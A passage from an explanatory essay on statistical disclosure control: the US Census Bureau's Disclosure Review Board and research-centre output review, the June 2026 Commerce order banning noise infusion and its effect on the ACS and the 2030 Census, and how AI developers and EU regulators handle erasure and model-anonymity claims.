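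The developer should repeat the audit when a stronger attack appears, when the model's parameters become public, or when it releases a new version. The auditor can keep the planted records and the coin flips secret and reuse them with each new attack. The ONS could do something similar with its census forms, as the Bureau did when it attacked tables it had already published. For a model that people can download, a repeat audit may be too late to protect anyone, but it can still show which other models need to be withdrawn or retrained.

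## Who approves a release, and what is made public

An attack test protects people only if someone can stop a release after seeing the result. At the US Census Bureau, this is the job of the Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee of 12 people that must clear official data products before publication.

The Board grew out of a narrower panel, as its former chair describes in McKenna (2019), *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board*. From 1981 the panel reviewed only microdata, and nobody formally reviewed tables. In the early 1990s a panel member found that colleagues were about to publish tables that cross-tabulated six characteristics for small areas. A cell with a count of one would have linked six facts about a single person. The Bureau's executives cut the number of characteristics. Around the same time, staff discovered that the divisions handling business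 statistics mostly chose by hand which cells to suppress, that their rules differed, and that none wanted to change. In 1995 the Board replaced the panel and had authority over every product.

In one case, the Board refused to release a file from a survey of families after the 1996 welfare reform. The file held answers about sex, alcohol and drugs from adolescents aged 12 to 17, whom the Bureau had promised confidentiality. The Bureau also planned to release a file about their households, and the two files shared enough fields for a parent to link them and read a child's answers. The executives decided that researchers could use the adolescents' file only inside secure centres.

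Approving a method does not ensure that staff apply it correctly. In 2010 the Board approved a product on condition that staff add a small amount of random noise to one variable. The programmer added systematic noise instead, which biased the estimates, and the Bureau learned of the error from data users. It withdrew and corrected the product. From 2011 it recruited disclosure avoidance officers, who check that each division has carried out the Board's decisions.

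### One table on its way out of a research centre

Outside researchers can analyse confidential records in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) after taking the oath that makes them liable to the same prison terms as Bureau staff. They first need permission to use the data, and an application is expected to take 24 weeks, according to CRS's *Census Bureau Data*, a report for Congress.

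Suppose a researcher has finished a study of earnings, based on 12,437 people, and wants to take one table home. The procedure in FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) has these steps:

1. The researcher rounds everything. Under a schedule from the Census Bureau (2018), the sample size becomes 12,500, a group of 11 people becomes "fewer than 15", and an estimated effect of 0.0234567 becomes 0.02346.
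2. The researcher assembles a folder with the table, a memo, the programs, the exact counts behind each estimate and the output of a program that checks the rounding.
3. The researcher updates the running total of estimates released from the same sample.
4. The centre's administrator reviews the folder and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, who can approve most requests. Researchers should allow at least eight weeks for this stage.
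5. If the request includes small cells or too many estimates, the officer takes it to the Board, which meets on Mondays.
6. The researcher receives the cleared table by email with an approval number, and must print that number in any paper that uses it.

A number such as CBDRB-FY20-P1234-R0001 identifies the fiscal year, the project and the request. A paper that draws on several requests has to print all their numbers. Official products also carry them, and the Bureau's *Protecting Confidentiality* page gives CBDRB-FY24-0086 for a set of population data. Anyone who later finds a problem in a published figure can therefore identify the decision that released it.

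Until the table is cleared, the researcher may not discuss its numbers by phone, even with a colleague in another centre. The handbook suggests that both open the same file and refer to cells by position, such as "column 2, row 5". Programs also need review because they can contain facts learned from the data. A line that selects incomes above 100,000 is usually acceptable, but a cutoff of 104,326 is not, because it probably came from the records. A list of county codes might reveal which counties a survey sampled.

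Researchers can get results released faster by asking to release only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant. These requests usually take about a week and, under the Bureau's companion handbook on methods, generally do not count toward the limit on output.

The Bureau publishes some of these rules and keeps others secret. Anyone can download the rounding program, but the software that checks whether one firm dominates a total contains thresholds that are not public. Under the rules, a researcher who reveals those thresholds has disclosed confidential information.

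The Bureau was also slow to publish failures of its disclosure protections. McKenna reports that staff reidentification studies succeeded on several surveys and helped the Board, which then had variables altered or removed. The Bureau kept those results confidential, but it later published the results of its attack on the 2010 tables.

### The text of the June 2026 order

Commerce Department order DAO 216-26, dated 4 June 2026, applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The department defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries" and declares any use of it inconsistent with its policy. Coarsening is the preferred method. Agencies may suppress data only if the law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would "substantially defeat" a product's accuracy or usability. Before releasing a product, the heads of both agencies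 must evaluate, with the department's lawyers, which laws apply to it.

The order makes accurate and objective information the department's primary goal, but it does not explain what was wrong with noise. A department spokesperson later told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*). NPR asked for examples and got no reply. At a statisticians' conference in August, the Bureau's leaders said that noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to users. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the leaders supported this with anecdotes but no research.

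Random rounding, which the Bureau still allows for some products, illustrates a reasonable case for the department's view. If the true count is 7, the agency publishes 5 three times in five and 10 otherwise, so that the average is right. A reader who sees a 5 knows that the true count lies between 1 and 9. Bell-curve noise gives no such firm limits, and a reader cannot see that a particular number is wrong.

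Firm limits also help attackers. If the agency rounds the same count separately in two tables and publishes 5 in one and 10 in the other, the first puts the count between 1 and 9 and the second between 6 and 14, so it must be between 6 and 9. An attacker can feed limits like these into the kind of solver that reconstructed the 2010 records. Under differential privacy, no combination of noisy counts rules out any answer with certainty, and the Bureau could calculate how much all of them revealed together. According to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, the Bureau has not yet said what method will replace this accounting.

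### Objections from data users

Five professional bodies, including the Population Association of America and the Association of Public Data Users, called for the department to rescind the order, according to the Population Reference Bureau (2026). One of their complaints was that the department issued the order as an internal directive, although a change of method on this scale normally goes through public comment and expert review.

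The Bureau answers that the order sets policy. Michael Hawes, who chaired the August session, said that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality "is inherently a policy decision". Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a research group, agrees and adds that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a judgement about acceptable risk. Jarosz and colleagues reply that prioritising accuracy may be a policy choice, but banning particular methods is a technical one.

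Hart is right about ε. But besides choosing a balance between accuracy and confidentiality, the order bans methods that might have given more of both. APDU argues that in many cases modern methods produce more accurate figures than rounding does. Where that is true, the ban works against the department's stated priority.

Small places stand to lose the most public data. APDU points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and that data for such places may appear only as part of larger areas. Quinterno (2026) reports in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that 59% of North Carolina's incorporated municipalities have at most 2,500 residents. Officials could apply to use a research centre instead, but a rural county may have no centre nearby and no staff to send.

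Jarosz and colleagues also describe leaked plans for the 2030 Census that cite the order as a reason to stop asking about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation on the main form. They regard the order as a pretext.

### The American Community Survey in late 2026

The American Community Survey (ACS) asks a sample of households each year about income, housing, education and some 40 other topics. The Bureau usually publishes one-year results in September for places with at least 65,000 residents, and five-year results in December for places of every size. On 4 August 2026 it postponed the one-year results for 2025 indefinitely while it worked out how to comply with the order. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask the department to resolve the problem.

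The delay was short. The Bureau rescheduled the results for 29 October, according to its notice to journalists (2026), and published its press kit for the *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) that day. The five-year results will also be late. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027.

Those five-year results will combine four years of answers protected under the old rules with one year protected under the new ones. Jarosz and colleagues report that the five-year release for 2029 will be the first without any noise. Until then, a change in a small town's figures may be partly due to the change in protection.

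The Census Bureau expects little effect on most economic indicators, which already rely on suppression, but County Business Patterns, which counts firms and their employees in small areas, needs a new method. Staff added noise to it by multiplying each company's figures by a secret number, such as one close to 0.9 or 1.1, before making the tables. For now, the Bureau will keep adding noise to its employment data from state unemployment insurance records, because agreements with about a dozen states require it.

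### Swapping and the 2030 Census

The order's definition does not obviously cover swapping, which moves real records and adds no random values. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, explained at the August session that researchers and the Bureau had classified swapping as noise for years, and that it changes the statistics for the records involved. The Board wrote this interpretation into its rules on 31 July.

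The Bureau therefore cannot keep its 2020 methods or return to those of 1990 to 2010, which disappoints some critics of differential privacy who wanted the older methods back. The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no separate count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened data unusable. The Board has also ruled out random rounding for 2030 Census products.

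The Bureau plans to publish trial data in mid-2027, consider public comments and make decisions in 2028. The trial will include a simulated version of the confidential file, so outsiders can compare protected tables with the simulated records used to make them, and measure errors and successful attacks without seeing anyone's real answers. They could not do this in 2010 or 2020. A later administration could revoke the order before 2030.

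The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said that its interpretation of Title 13 had not changed and that the law still prohibits releases that would allow reidentification, including through reconstruction. If the Board enforces this, people should be as well protected as before, and the Bureau will have to publish less in its tables. The risk is that political pressure for detailed tables will be more visible to the Board than the threat of a reconstruction that nobody has yet attempted.

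### What developers do with an erasure request

AI developers have no equivalent of the Board that outsiders can observe. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all let people make requests about their personal data, but these procedures mainly affect a model's outputs, stored chats or future training.

People can use a form to ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. The form asks for the prompts that produced the data, and OpenAI weighs each request against the public's interest in the information. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could not block it without blocking everything else about the person.

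When Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products in 2025 for permission to train on their chats, it explained that withdrawing permission later would stop only future use. The chats stay in models already trained on them and in training runs already under way. Google lets users delete their conversations with its Gemini chatbot, but for up to three years it keeps those that human reviewers have seen, stored separately from the user's account. Meta invited Europeans to object before it started training on their public posts in May 2025. It has also published the parameters of its Llama models, so it cannot correct copies on other people's computers.

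None of these procedures commits a company to changing the parameters of a finished model. This is defensible because approximate unlearning often leaves the data recoverable, and a company that claims only to filter outputs is more accurate than one that claims to have unlearned someone's data. But the person who made the request can usually check the result only by prompting the model, while the company decides what the request covers, applies the remedy and judges whether it worked.

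Regulators can check compliance, although they rarely have the data or computing power to attack a model themselves. Under the GDPR, a national authority can demand information and order erasure. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum to confirm in a sworn statement that it had deleted the models covered by its order. A false statement would have been a crime, but the order did not provide for a technical test.

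### When a model counts as anonymous

European law does not require erasure from a model that contains no personal data, so developers have a strong incentive to show that their models are anonymous. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not store personal data, and that people's rights therefore apply to a system's inputs and outputs.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It declined to presume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A developer who says so must show that two things are very unlikely, taking into account every means that the developer or anyone else might reasonably use:

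- someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data through prompts, deliberately or by accident.

The EDPB expects authorities to look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, how it trained the model and how well the model withstood attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction. The developer must keep records of all this. If the records do not support the claim that the model is anonymous, an authority can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, without first extracting anyone's data from the model.

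This comes closer to the Census Bureau's approach than anything the developers have adopted voluntarily. It covers attackers as well as ordinary users, and puts the burden of proof on the organisation that releases the product. Like Title 13, it sets no number for an acceptable risk. It also lacks the Bureau's comparison with guessing, so an authority would have to decide whether a correct answer about Alice came from her data or from facts about people like her. Any review would come after a model's release, because no authority has to approve it beforehand.

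Later decisions have not settled what removal requires:

- In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts. It considered the safeguards and the chance to object before training, in a fast procedure that did not examine a finished model.
- In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case about coded survey comments, that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another that cannot identify anyone. A developer might use this reasoning about its parameters, but the EDPB's test also counts the means available to other people.
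- In November 2025 a court in Munich found that song lyrics an OpenAI model had memorised were copies present in the model. That was a copyright case, though the finding conflicts with the idea that models store no content.

In its 2025 guidance, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, accepts output filters where retraining would be disproportionate, although filters are a weaker remedy than removing the data. It prefers filters that apply general rules against revealing personal data over filters that block a list of people who have complained.

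### Practices that need no statute

The Census Bureau's powers come from law, but most of its routine procedures do not. A company's directors could decide to adopt many of them.

| Bureau's practice | A developer's version | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Written release rules | Pass marks for attack tests, fixed before anyone runs them | Company policy |
| A board that can refuse | A committee outside the product team that can hold back a model | Company policy, and executives who accept refusals |
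| Disclosure avoidance officers | Staff who repeat the tests on the version customers use | Company policy |
| Approval numbers | A number for each removal and model version, linked to the test records | Company policy |
| A running total of output | A log of all versions and the deletions between them | Company policy |
| Secure research centres | Outside testers who examine the parameters on the company's computers | Contracts |
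| Prison for disclosure | None | Law |

Approval numbers would be the easiest census practice to adopt. If Alice asks a company to remove her data now, she may learn only that it has acted on her request. The company could instead send a numbered reply stating that it has blocked her address in its chatbot, has excluded 37 documents from future training and has not changed the current model's parameters. She could give the number to a regulator, who could then ask the company for the file. The company should publish only totals, to avoid naming the people who asked.

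Tiered access would answer the objection that a company cannot let strangers examine a valuable model. The Census Bureau lets researchers work with records far more sensitive than most parameters, but only on its own computers, and an officer must clear anything they take away. A developer could let outside auditors run attacks under similar conditions. The auditors would need the right to publish a failure after a fixed delay, since a company that can veto their report has little reason to fear it. A contract can give them that right, but a careless auditor could not be imprisoned for breaching it, so the company would have to rely on damages and on keeping the parameters on its premises.

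An internal board is harder for a developer to copy, because its power depends on people who may want the release approved. The Disclosure Review Board could refuse the adolescents' file partly because Title 13 made disclosure illegal for the bureau's executives too. A developer's committee would answer to executives who lose money when a launch is delayed. Adding outside members and publishing the number of refusals would help. A company could also write its release rules into contracts with customers, who could sue if it ignored them.

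Even a statutory agency's rules depend on its superiors. In 2026 the department changed the permitted methods without the public review that data users expected, and the Board then had to apply the new rules. The department could not change the duty of confidentiality, because only Congress can do that. A developer's directors can change both the methods and the promise of confidentiality, unless a law or contract fixes the promise.
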